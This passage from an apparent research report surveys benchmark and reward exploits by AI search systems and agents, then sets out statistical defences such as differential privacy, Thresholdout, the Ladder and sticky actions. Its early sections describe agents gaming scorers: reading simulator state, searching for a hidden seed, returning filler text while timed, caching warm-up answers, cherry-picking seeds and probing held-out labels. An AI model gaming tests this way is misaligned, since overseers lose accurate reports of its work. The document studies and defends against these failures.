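During development, the autoresearch system produced a program that read the rest of the availability record from the simulator's internal state. The record included when cheap machines would disappear, so the program could schedule the job perfectly, and it scored −85.4. The starting program scored −96.5 in the final comparison, and the best legitimate program, also from the autoresearch system, scored −87.6.

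Compared with the starting program, the legitimate program saved $8.90 and the exploit saved $11.10. Borthwick and colleagues describe the exploit's score as far better than any legitimate one, but the difference was only $2.20, and anyone watching the scores could easily have mistaken the exploit for another legitimate improvement. Testing on new availability records would not have exposed it either, because the program could have read those in the same way.

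This search did not train a neural network, so it had no inner loop that could find the flaw. The language model found the flaw while writing code, and the outer loop favored code that exploited it because that code scored higher.

### What a denominator adds

Unlike most case reports, this one includes searches that did not find the exploit. More than 20 preliminary runs with RoboPhD and GEPA all failed to find it. If the runs were independent and each had the same chance of finding it, 20 failures would put that chance below about 14%, at 95% confidence.

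It does not show that RoboPhD and GEPA are safe from the exploit. If each run had a 2% chance of producing the exploit, 20 runs would all avoid it about 67% of the time, but 100 runs would produce it at least once 87% of the time.

Nor do the clean runs show that the autoresearch system is more prone to exploits, because Borthwick and colleagues do not report how many times they ran it. Suppose they ran it *m* times, the other systems ran 20 times between them, and all runs were equally likely to find the flaw. Given that exactly one run found it, the probability that this run belonged to the autoresearch system is

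*m* / (*m* + 20)

This is about 5% for a single autoresearch run, which would be some evidence of a real difference. It is 50% for 20 runs, and the result would then be no evidence of one.

Borthwick and colleagues suggest that agents with tools are more likely to find such shortcuts, especially in a single unconstrained session. All three systems used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model could not run code or open files in GEPA, which might explain why GEPA missed the exploit. It could do both in RoboPhD, though, so tools alone do not explain the difference. RoboPhD starts a new session for each program, and one long session may give a model more time to explore the simulator, but one exploit is too few to test this idea.

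An older case shows why one method's failure to exploit a scorer is weak evidence that another method won't. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including one from NetHack, a text-based dungeon game. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down, and earlier learning methods had often failed at it. In 2024, a new method was scored as succeeding in 40% of attempts. The trained agent stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold, which makes the player's character hallucinate. Monsters then appear as other creatures at random, and the scorer recorded a success as soon as one next to the agent looked like the Oracle.

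In this case the inner loop found the flaw through ordinary reinforcement learning. The method's designers suspected that earlier algorithms had missed it because they explored less. The chance of an exploit therefore depends on how capable the search is as well as on the simulator, and a simulator with a record of clean runs may still be exploited by a better algorithm or language model.

### Programs fitted to a fixed test

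In the game CoreWars, small programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, is to write a strong warrior. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 exploited the way the benchmark ran matches. Each opponent fought 100 rounds in a row, always in the same way, and a small area of memory kept its contents between rounds.

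The agent recognised this structure and wrote a warrior that alternated between two ready-made strategies in the early rounds, then used whichever won more often for the remaining rounds. The agent found the flaw by reasoning, without any training or a search over many configurations.

Shao and colleagues class this as a loophole because the task was meant to test the design of a single robust warrior. They expect the program to do poorly against other opponents, but they do not report testing this. Since the program learns which strategy works, it might cope well with a new opponent as long as the memory persisted. Adapting to an opponent is also a skill, so a different designer might have welcomed the solution.

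A clearer example comes from a set of tests that Shao and colleagues built to find out whether their audit could detect subtle shortcuts, so it does not indicate how often agents behave this way. The task was a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and has to learn which is best. The simulator generated the payoffs from a random seed. One agent assumed that the seed was 42. Another wrote a program that tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round's data almost exactly. The program could then work out the hidden payoffs and choose the best option every time. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for a genuine solution.

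Changing the seed would defeat the agent that assumed the seed was 42, but not the agent that searched for it, as long as the new seed lay within the range that agent tried. Although both agents exploit the same random-number generator, the first produces a sampling gap, which fresh seeds expose, and the second produces a validity gap, which remains under fresh seeds.

### Shortcuts that survive a held-out split

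In a project called the Automated Alignment Researcher, research agents found dataset shortcuts that worked equally well on held-out data. According to Akhbari, the agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, and a single score measured how close the strong model came to the performance it would have reached with correct labels. The shortcut in maths problems was to give the most frequent answer, and in programming problems it was to group solutions by the language model that had written them.

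Akhbari lists three other exploits from the same project. Some agents ran a method privately with many seeds and shared only the best result. Some submitted each possible label for a held-out example and compared the scores, which revealed the correct label. Others ran the unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) directly, so they did not need the weak model or the strong one.

The agents devised all four exploits through their own reasoning, and the project's search for higher scores rewarded those exploits. Rerunning the method with new seeds would correct a score that came from choosing the best seed. Testing on new examples from a holdout set the agents had not queried would make the labels they discovered useless. Neither remedy would stop the shortcuts in the maths and programming data.

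### Searches that fooled their own judge

When a language model does the scoring, its mistakes become part of what the search optimises. Dharna and colleagues recount two examples from 2024.

ACES generates programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle that is supposed to require a certain combination of skills, such as recursion or handling text. A second model reads the code and labels the skills it requires. The system files the puzzle under that label and is designed to fill as many of the possible combinations as it can.

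In one experiment, the collection started with only three puzzles. The first model began putting long comments at the top of its code, listing skills that the code did not use. The second model copied the lists, and the collection filled up with simple scripts labelled as sophisticated puzzles. Dharna and colleagues describe the first model as lying, but it had been told which skills to include and may have been repeating its instructions in the comments. Either way, the outer loop rewarded the comments by counting each mislabelled puzzle as progress.

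The other system, Rainbow Teaming, searches for prompts that cause a language model to give unsafe answers, so that its developers can correct the weakness. Its evolutionary search repeatedly rewrote prompts and kept those whose answers a classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. Some rewritten prompts were so unusual that the classifier rated harmless answers as unsafe. The search kept these prompts, and the collection filled with attacks that did not work.

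Rainbow Teaming is the clearest example among these cases of selection on a score favouring an exploit. The outer loop found the flaw without any training, and nothing in the account suggests that a model reasoned about the classifier. Some of the rewritten prompts happened to mislead the classifier, and selection kept them because they scored well, much as in the simplest model of selection.

### Faster code that skips the work

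Programs that optimise other programs need a checker to confirm that the faster code still does its job. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Aligning Autoresearch* where the checker was too weak. An agent that had to speed up the software that runs a language model produced a version that returned meaningless filler text whenever it was being timed. The measured speed rose by 47%, from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. That increase is large but believable, so the score alone would not have raised suspicion.

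Another test that Shao and colleagues built had a timing flaw. The benchmark ran a routine three times to warm up and then timed it on the same inputs. The agent's code stored the answers during the warm-up, then looked them up in about 0.009 milliseconds when the timing started. Storing earlier results is a normal programming technique, so the code does not look improper to a reader who does not know how the timing works. Shao and colleagues found the same weakness in an existing benchmark, AutoLab, which times the code for a sorting task on fixed inputs.

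In both examples the agent's reasoning found the flaw.

A scorer can also fail without any exploration by the agent. In a task to summarise a book chapter, an agent read the chapter and stopped, and the benchmark gave full marks to its empty submission. Like the faulty error function that gave AIRA₂ a false perfect score, this kind of flaw can be triggered without a clever strategy. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will keep one that gets a perfect score this way.

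### Selective reporting and missing rates

These cases prove that such exploits are possible, but not how common they are, because people do not report cases at random.

Some selection effects in case reports make exploits look more common than they are. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts for being surprising. They conclude that modern language models can "supercharge" the old failures, but their collection can't show how common the failures are, because nobody knows how many ordinary projects there were for each surprising one.

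Case reports are also a selected sample, because researchers leave some exploits unpublished and fail to notice others. Dharna and colleagues write that researchers mostly share such stories informally, and 16 of their 26 accounts had not been documented before. Zhang and colleagues' exploit was hard to miss because it crashed the simulator. In another of the accounts, researchers were training teams of agents to fight battles in StarCraft II, and the rewards rose as they had hoped. They had to watch the games to discover that the agents had learned to leave the area in which they were in control, which made the game's built-in AI take over and fight for them.

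Exploits are harder to find in long logs. Li and colleagues collected 169 logs of research agents, each containing at least one instance of reward hacking. The typical log had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the hack. They asked language models to identify the commands involved in the hacks, and the best model scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. Even models that were looking for hacks had this much trouble finding them, so many exploits in unexamined projects have probably gone unreported.

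Systematic audits come closer to measuring rates. Shao and colleagues used a language model to check 2,385 records of agents at work on a range of benchmarks. The results vary enormously, partly because the counts do not mean the same thing:

| Benchmark | Flagged | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 331 of 494 (67%) | Successful runs only |
| AutoLab | 24 of 36 (67%) | Tasks that offered a shortcut, whether or not the agent used it |
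| Terminal-Bench | 4 of 52 (8%) | Runs chosen because they looked suspicious |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 0 of 139 (0%) | Runs not chosen for looking suspicious |

On Frontier Science, which tests scientific reasoning, most of the flagged agents had found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. The 494 successful runs came from 960 attempts, so about 34% of all attempts ended in a misleading pass. In a check against 53 runs labelled by hand, the audit missed 9 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones.

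Instructions also affect the rate of hacking. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely hacked when the task explicitly prohibited it, and that the few hacks they saw were of only a few types. They therefore inserted artificial hacks into honest logs to get enough examples, and only 41 of their 169 logs contain natural hacks. Because they built the collection this way, that proportion doesn't measure how often agents hack.

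Even a perfect audit of single runs would estimate only *p*(1), the chance that one ordinary run produces an exploit. To learn whether *p*(*n*) rises with *n*, researchers would have to record how many configurations each search tried and how often the one it kept was an exploit. The cheetah study comes closest, because Zhang and colleagues published the spread of final scores for each search method. But they did not count the runs that cartwheeled, and a high score is only an indirect sign of cartwheeling.

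## Reusable holdouts: differential privacy and leaderboard rules

A team with only 200 hand-written coding tasks, or fifty trials on a physical robot, can't draw fresh test examples whenever it wants, but it can reuse the old ones more safely by limiting what each score reveals about them. One way to do this is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single data point can affect a procedure's output. Computer scientists developed it so that analysts could study a dataset without exposing any one person's record. Dwork and colleagues showed that it also prevents overfitting.

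### Why private answers prevent overfitting

A search can overfit fifty episodes only by adapting the policy to details of particular ones, such as a chair that blocks the doorway in episode 17. Suppose that replacing episode 17 with another episode would hardly change the probability of anything the team sees. Then the final policy can't have adapted much to that chair, and it should succeed on episode 17 about as often as on an episode from outside the holdout. If the same is true of the other 49 episodes, the holdout score is close to the expected score.

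The formal definition compares two datasets, *S* and *S*′, that differ in one example. A randomised procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible outputs,

P(*A*(*S*) is in *O*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*S*′) is in *O*) + δ

Here ε is the privacy limit, and τ is the error in a score. When ε is small, e^ε is about 1 + ε, so ε = 0.02 means that swapping one example can make any output at most about 2% more likely. The term δ is a tiny allowance for rare outcomes and is often zero.

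The holdout's keeper can meet this definition by adding noise to the reported success rate. Swapping one of *n* examples changes that rate by at most 1/*n*. The noise can be drawn from a Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves placed back to back. If the noise has an average size of *b*, then ε = 1/(*nb*). With 5,000 examples and noise averaging one percentage point, ε is 0.02.

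Two properties make the definition useful for adaptive search. First, anything the team computes from private answers is also private, including its next policy, however the team chooses it. Second, *k* answers, each with limit ε, have a combined limit of at most *k*ε, even if each query depends on the earlier answers.

The step from privacy to accurate scores is short when δ is zero:

1. Take one holdout example, *x*, and imagine the same search on a holdout in which a fresh example has replaced *x*.
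2. That search never used *x*, so its final policy succeeds on *x* with the same probability as on any new example.
3. By the definition, the real search's final policy succeeds on *x* with at most e^ε times that probability.
4. This holds for every example in the holdout. The average holdout score is therefore at most e^ε times the average true score.

With ε = 0.05 and a true success rate of 84%, the holdout score averages at most 88.3%. This argument covers only the average, and some experts knew it before 2014. Dwork and colleagues proved that large errors are also rare. Their later paper on holdout reuse shows that if ε is no larger than τ, the chance that the holdout overstates the final score by τ or more is at most 3 exp(−τ²*n*). For a model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of exp(−2τ²*n*), so adaptive search under this limit reduces the holdout's accuracy about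 as much as losing half the examples would.

### The price in noise

Keeping ε that small over many queries is difficult. Suppose the parcel team wants forty scores from a holdout of 5,000 episodes, with τ = 5 points. The forty limits must add up to 0.05, so each answer gets 0.05/40, and the noise must average 40/(5,000 × 0.05) = 0.16, or 16 points, which makes the scores useless for choosing between policies. Reducing the noise to one point would take 80,000 episodes. If the team had instead taken only forty keep-or-revert decisions from exact scores on the 5,000 episodes, the guaranteed bound on the error from counting bits would have been 5.6 points, with no added noise.

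Noise helps in much longer searches. If δ can be slightly above zero, the combined limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries. With a total δ of one in a million, 10,000 small limits combine to about 526 times a single one, instead of 10,000 times. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the holdout then needs about √*k*/τ² examples for *k* adaptive queries, while collecting a fresh test set for each query takes about *k*/τ². For a fixed τ, *n* examples can therefore answer about *n*² adaptive queries instead of about *n*. The first proof by Dwork and colleagues has τ^2.5 in place of τ². Halving the acceptable error still requires at least four times as many examples.

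The same paper describes a method that answers nearly exponentially many adaptive queries, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible data points, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for data with 100 yes-or-no attributes.

### Thresholdout

Most queries in an ordinary project don't need a noisy answer, because the model does about as well on the holdout as it did in training. Thresholdout, the algorithm in Dwork and colleagues' paper on holdout reuse, adds noise and uses up its budget only when the two scores disagree. The keeper chooses a threshold *T*, a noise level σ and a budget *B*, and adds Laplace noise of average size 2σ to the threshold. For each model the team submits, the algorithm then does the following:

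1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
2. It computes the model's score on the training data and on the holdout.
3. It draws fresh noise of average size 4σ, adds it to the noisy threshold, and compares the result with the difference between the two scores.
4. If the difference is no larger, it returns the training score unchanged and the budget stays the same.
5. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score plus noise of average size σ. It also takes one unit from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

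Suppose the threshold is 4 points, the noise is small, and the parcel team scores policies on separate training and holdout episodes. If a policy scores 90% in training and 88% on the holdout, the team sees 90%. If the holdout score is 80% instead, the team sees something like 80.6% and has one fewer such answer left.

The team could have computed the training score itself, so when it gets that score back, it learns only that the training and holdout scores roughly agree. The noise in the threshold hides exactly how closely they agree. Without it, someone could make small adjustments to a model until the answer switched from one kind to the other, then work out the exact holdout score from the switching point.

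For a holdout of *n* examples, the privacy limit is 2*B*/(σ*n*), which depends on the budget *B* but not on the number of queries. Thresholdout can therefore answer a number of queries exponential in *n*, as long as fewer than about *n*² of them overfit the training data. A team that keeps submitting overfitted models will use up the budget, and stop getting answers, much sooner.

### The random-label experiment

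Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random numerical attributes. A coin toss decided each label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data.

Following a common routine, the simulated analyst measures how strongly each attribute correlates with the label, first in the training data and then in the holdout. It keeps an attribute if the two correlations have the same sign and both exceed one standard error. It then predicts each label by a vote of the chosen attributes. Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times.

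With an ordinary holdout and 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training data and the holdout. Both figures are wrong because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes, though their agreement would reassure most analysts. On the holdout, attributes that pass the check have an average chance correlation with the label of about 1.5 standard errors, or only 0.015. Combining 500 of them multiplies the effect by √500 to 0.34 standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of 63%.

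In the other arm, the analyst could use the holdout only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04. An attribute's training and holdout correlations typically differ by about 0.014, so Thresholdout nearly always returned the training correlation. The choice of attributes therefore depended almost entirely on chance patterns in the training data, and the holdout remained close to a fresh sample. The final classifier scored about 50% on both the holdout and new data. Thresholdout reported this score to within its threshold, since it could return the training score unchanged if that was less than 4 points too high.

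A safeguard that revealed nothing about the holdout data would also prevent overfitting, so Dwork and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal. The best possible classifier for this data is right about 61% of the time. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier, and the reported accuracy was again valid.

The formal guarantee covers neither experiment, because Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires, and Gaussian instead of Laplace noise. They write that the constants in the proof "are not intended for direct application".

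### How large the holdout must be

The theorem's constants are large. For 1,000 answers, each within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, it requires a holdout of about 17 million examples. Collecting a separate test set for each query would take about 530 examples per set, or 530,000 in all.

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, made the same comparison for noisy answers in general. They combined the best available proofs and found that noise beats separate test sets only when both the dataset and the number of queries are very large. For plain noisy answers on 5,000 examples, their improved bound is within a factor of 2.5 of the error that a deliberate attack can cause, so better proofs could lower it only a little further without assumptions about the analyst. For Thresholdout,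 the bound remains far above the error caused by any attack they tried.

They also cite a 2018 study by Gossmann and colleagues, who adapted Thresholdout to classifiers in medical imaging, where test cases are expensive and people do reuse them. According to Rogers and colleagues, that study's guarantees need "unrealistically large" datasets.

De Stefani and Upfal (2019), in *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level*, object to adding noise because it has to grow with the number of adaptive queries, and too much of it hides the signal the analyst is looking for. Their alternative, RadaBound, returns exact averages. After each query, it estimates the Rademacher complexity of the functions tested so far, which measures how well the best of them could match a random pattern of plus and minus signs on the data. It stops answering when this estimate implies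 too high a risk of overfitting. They report that RadaBound needs a holdout orders of magnitude smaller than the differentially private method does.

The paper's criticism of noise is consistent with the calculations above, but its guarantee looks too strong. In the majority-vote attack with 10,000 random lists and 10,000 labels, twice the Rademacher complexity of the lists is about 4 points. Adding the vote to the lists hardly changes this figure, because it is only one more function, yet the vote's score is 29 points too high. It is hard to see how a limit based on this quantity could protect exact answers from every adaptive analyst, which is the paper's aim.

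### Guessing first and checking afterwards

Rogers and colleagues propose a method, Guess and Check, that takes advantage of the fact that most analysts are not attackers. It splits the data in two. Any procedure may use the first part to guess an answer and a margin of error, which can be much narrower than any theorem supports. The keeper then computes the same quantity on the second part and releases the guess if the two answers are close enough to validate the margin. Otherwise, the keeper releases a rounded answer from the second part, and later checks become stricter because the failure has revealed something about that part.

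The guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of passes and failures. If failures are rare, few sequences are possible, so an analyst who seldom overfits gets narrow margins.

Rogers and colleagues tested the method on up to 40,000 simulated queries. It outperformed separate test sets when there were about 2,000 or more examples, and answered roughly 100 times as many queries as the best worst-case bound allowed. In one run with 30,000 examples, only 4 of the 40,000 checks failed, and the guaranteed margin was nearly always less than twice the largest actual error. However, the simulated analyst asked hard, adaptive queries only at perfect-square query numbers, about 200 of the 40,000, and Rogers and colleagues tuned each method to this pattern. A project in which every trial depends on the previous one might have more failed checks and wider margins.

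### The Ladder

Entrants in a competition mainly want to know the best score so far, so the leaderboard doesn't need to give an accurate score for every model. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm uses this weaker requirement to avoid adding noise. The organiser fixes a step size η, for example one percentage point. If a new submission beats the best posted score by more than η, the leaderboard posts the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the entrant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

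Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about 1/η improvements, however many submissions there are. The leaderboard's whole history can be reconstructed from a list of each improvement's time and score. For *k* submissions, the list takes about (1/η) log₂(*k*/η) bits, and the error it permits is of order √(bits/*n*). A larger step η reduces the number of bits revealed but makes the posted scores coarser. With the step that best balances these effects, the error is of order (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Posting exact scores permits an error of order √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with the number of submissions.

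The hardness results limit efficient methods to about *n*² adaptive queries, but they don't apply here because they concern keepers who must answer every query accurately. The guarantee is still loose at realistic sizes. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 examples, Blum and Hardt's formula gives an error of about 22 points even with the best step size.

The Ladder did much better than that in their simulation of the majority-vote attack. They used a version with no fixed step, which requires a submission to beat the best one by at least *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the per-example differences between the two submissions' errors. The attacker's vote included only the lists that had set a new best score. The leaderboard's error was no larger than the luck expected from the best of that many random lists. Each new record makes the next less likely, so the number of records grows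 only with the logarithm of *k*, and the attacker has few lists to combine.

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting the quality of photographs. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, with only a few neighbouring places changing in the top ten. This competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary leaderboard. It can't show how entrants would have behaved under the Ladder, because they designed their submissions while seeing Kaggle's usual scores.

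A leaderboard with many teams needs a separate Ladder for each team, and a team could get around that by using several accounts. Blum and Hardt instead propose one Ladder for each place in the ranking.

### One bit per submission

Bertran and colleagues replaced the posted score with a single bit, whether the new model beat the best so far, and their research agents did just as well. The leaderboard closes after a fixed number of submissions or improvements. The limit on overfitting comes from counting the possible sequences of answers, here for up to 50 submissions and 7 improvements:

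1. The first submission has nothing to beat, so its answer is always "improved".
2. The model that makes the seventh improvement depends on where the other improvements fell. At most 6 of them occupy places among the remaining 49 submissions, apart from the first, and the number of ways to choose 6 places from 49 is 13,983,816.
3. As in the bit-counting argument, each sequence leads to one model, so there is a fixed list of at most 13,983,816 models.
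4. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to the list. To be 95% confident about all seven improvements together, the calculation allows each a failure probability of 0.05/7.

If *N* is the number of sequences that lead to a given improvement, the margin of error is

√( ln(2*N* × 7/0.05) / 2*n* )

For the first improvement, *N* is 1. The margins for a holdout of 5,000 examples, and for a benchmark of 200 tasks that a model either passes or fails, are:

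| Improvement | Possible sequences | 5,000 examples | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | ±2.4 points | ±11.9 points |
| Second | 49 | ±3.1 | ±15.4 |
| Fourth | 18,424 | ±3.9 | ±19.7 |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | ±4.7 | ±23.5 |

The number of possible models grows fourteen-million-fold between the first improvement and the seventh, but the margin only doubles. Both margins are five times as wide with 200 tasks as with 5,000 examples. Even without any search, a single model tested once on the 200 tasks has a margin of ±9.6 points. A benchmark would need about 4,400 tasks to reduce the margin at the seventh improvement to ±5 points.

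These margins also determine how much progress a team can certify. If the intervals for the first and seventh improvements must not overlap, the measured gain between them must exceed 7 points on 5,000 examples or 35 points on 200 tasks, and few projects start with scores low enough to gain 35 points.

Hoeffding's inequality gives wider intervals than necessary for scores near 0% or 100%, because these scores vary less by chance. Bertran and colleagues also give a sharper formula for accuracies. For a model that scored 94% on the 5,000 images of their CIFAR-10 validation set, it narrows the interval at the last improvement from 4.7 points on either side of the score to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above. On 200 tasks, the lower bound for a score of 90% at the seventh improvement would still be only about 71%.

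The team has to set both limits before the search starts. If it chose 50 and 7 after the search to fit the result, the count of sequences would be too low. The margin is also invalid if test items have leaked into the language model's training data.

### When the search can lower its own threshold

Investors do a form of outer-loop tuning when they simulate many trading strategies on past prices and keep the one with the best Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. A standard correction estimates how high the best ratio would be by luck alone and rejects the winner if its ratio is lower. Analysts normally apply this correction after the search. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) applies it during a search run by a language model, so each new strategy must exceed a threshold based on all the trials so far.

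The bar is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios seen so far, multiplied by how many standard deviations above average the luckiest of *N* random trials would typically be. That multiplier grows roughly like √(2 ln *N*).

Both factors change when the search tries another strategy, and adding a mediocre strategy can lower the bar. Suppose the search has made *N* trials and the next one scores exactly the average. The standard deviation falls by a fraction of about 1/(2*N*), because the new trial increases the count but adds nothing to the sum of squared deviations. The second factor rises by a fraction of only about 1/(2*N* ln *N*). After 30 trials, one more average strategy therefore lowers the bar by about 1.2%. Thirty more would lower it by about a fifth, and a strategy that had failed before might then pass.

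Gençay confirmed the effect by inserting thirty near-copies of average strategies into twelve recorded searches. The bar fell in every search that was still running at that point, typically by 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio. In further tests, setting a minimum standard deviation reduced the typical fall to 0.05, and a rule that the bar may never go down eliminated it. That rule still leaves a milder incentive to avoid adventurous trials once a search has found a good candidate, because a wide spread of results could raise the bar permanently.

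The study does not show that a language model learns to exploit the bar. When GPT-4.1 could see the bar and the bar could fall, 69% of its strategies were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it saw only the ordinary results and 64% under the rule against falling. The differences are in the direction Gençay predicted, but each figure is the median of only three runs.

In the main experiment, all 16 searches without the correction reported a strategy. Of the 37 searches with it, 36 reported finding nothing worth certifying. These refusals seem to have been reasonable, because no selected strategy, with or without the correction, had a Sharpe ratio clearly different from zero on later data. But a rule that rejected everything would have produced almost the same results. Gençay included no strategy known to be good, so the study does not measure how often the correction would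 reject a real discovery.

Counting trials is harder when many of them are similar. By one measure, a hundred strategies in these searches amounted to only six to eight independent ones. Using the smaller number would lower the bar, but the search could then also lower it by producing near-copies, which reduce the estimated number of independent trials. Gençay therefore uses the full count to set the bar and reports the smaller one only after the search ends.

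Blum and Hardt's version of the Ladder without a fixed step has a related weakness, because the gain it requires shrinks when a submission nearly copies the previous best. If an entrant reverses two wrong predictions, the score rises by 2/*n*, while the required gain is only about 1.4/*n*, so the leaderboard accepts the change. On 4,000 coin-toss labels, an entrant could reverse predictions two at a time and keep each accepted change. Both predictions are wrong in about a quarter of the pairs, so 2,000 submissions would raise the score from 50% to 75% without any skill. A fixed step of one point would reject all these changes, and a limit of seven improvements would stop the entrant after a few labels. Blum and Hardt describe the variable step as mainly heuristic.

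It is therefore safer to fix an automated outer loop's threshold and limits before the search starts than to calculate them from trials the search selects.

### Why an exploit passes

All these methods estimate the score that a model would get on new examples from the same source, under the same scorer, so they can limit the sampling gap but not the validity gap. The parcel-throwing policy A has an expected simulator score of 84%, and the honest policy B has 82%. Suppose the team has enough training and holdout episodes for both policies to score close to these figures in both sets.

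Thresholdout returns 84% without using any budget, because A scores 84% both in training and on the holdout. A Ladder with a step of one point accepts A as a clear improvement on B. The one-bit leaderboard reports "improved", and its margin of error correctly describes how far A's score might be from 84% on new simulated episodes. Differential privacy makes no difference either, because A did not learn to throw from any particular holdout episode, and replacing one would not change how well throwing works. On the physical robot, A still delivers only 54% of its parcels, while B delivers 78%.

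## Changing the environment and the tests to expose exploits

A policy can still learn to throw parcels even if the team protects the holdout. To expose an exploit, the team has to change something the exploit depends on, such as the room, the physics or the scorer. Changing one of these will usually not expose exploits that depend on another.

### Tuning on some environments and testing on others

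Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) argue in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should hold out whole environments as well as episodes. A simulator supplies unlimited fresh episodes, so they consider overfitting to particular episodes a minor problem. But the simulator also lets a designer try unlimited settings in one environment until the algorithm works well only there. In the extreme case, an "algorithm" for MountainCar could start with the known best policy and outperform every learning algorithm without learning anything.

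Whiteson and colleagues propose defining a distribution of environments, then tuning on some and testing on others. In the open version, designers know the distribution and can sample from it freely, and the evaluator draws new environments for the test. This fails if the distribution is wrong. For example, designers of a helicopter controller may know real winds only roughly, so a controller tuned to the published wind distribution may fail outdoors. Whiteson and colleagues call this "uncertainty overfitting", and it produces a validity gap. In the secret version, designers see only a fixed set of tuning environments. This protects better, but it requires a trusted third party and suits a single competition better than years of research, because the distribution has to stay secret.

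Whiteson and colleagues varied the noise, starting positions and sensor scales of three standard tasks. They compared a learning method that adapts to the range of its sensor readings with one that assumes a fixed range. For each method, they tried 3,024 configurations on 25 environments and ran the best one on 100 new environments. The adaptive method clearly did better, and roughly matched a "cheater" that was given the correct ranges. If there had been only one environment, a designer could have looked up the range, and the ability to adapt would have seemed useless. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the variations to favour the adaptive method. They also don't report how far the best configurations' scores fell between the 25 environments and the 100, so the experiment doesn't measure how much overfitting this way of testing prevents.

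The Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark of about 60 Atari games, had a similar rule from the start. Its creators set aside five games for tuning and meant the others only for testing. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers applied the rule inconsistently, with some tuning on all the games and others tuning separately for each one. It recommends going back to the split. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* proposes the milder rule of judging an algorithm by the one hyperparameter setting that does best across all the environments.

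If the parcel team did its tuning in eight of its twelve rooms and tested in the other four, it would detect policies that had adapted to the layout of the eight, but not throwing, which works in all twelve.

### Generated levels

Software can generate far more game levels than people can build by hand. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game with generated levels, and found surprisingly strong overfitting to the training levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommends training on 500 levels of each game and testing on others. Even with 500 training levels, agents did much better on those levels than on new ones in most of the benchmark's games.

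The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied the number of random seeds used in training and tested on 100 others. When a simulated arm had to throw a ball into a box, five training seeds were enough for it to handle new box positions. When only one of five boxes counted, the arm still overfitted with 100 training seeds.

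These studies keep some levels out of the inner loop. If researchers then use those test levels to choose between configurations, they are again reusing a holdout, although they can easily generate new levels to replace it. Any flaw in the generator or the scorer will still be present in every new level.

### Sticky actions

The original Atari benchmark had no randomness. Each game always began in the same state, and the same button presses always gave the same score. An agent could therefore do well by memorising a sequence of presses, and running it for more episodes would not have revealed this, because every episode was identical.

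Machado and colleagues demonstrate this with the Brute, a program that records every sequence of actions it has tried, repeats the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random change to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy is *sticky actions*. At each time step there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. If a memorised sequence depends on 20 precisely timed changes of action, the chance that all 20 happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late action on its next move.

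Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN, a well-known neural-network method, with and without sticky actions. The average scores on the five tuning games were:

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
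| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it scored less than a quarter as high. A third method, which learns without a neural network, lost between 1% and 19% of its score. This is strong evidence that a small change to the environment can distinguish an exploit from a legitimate policy without lowering the legitimate policy's score much.

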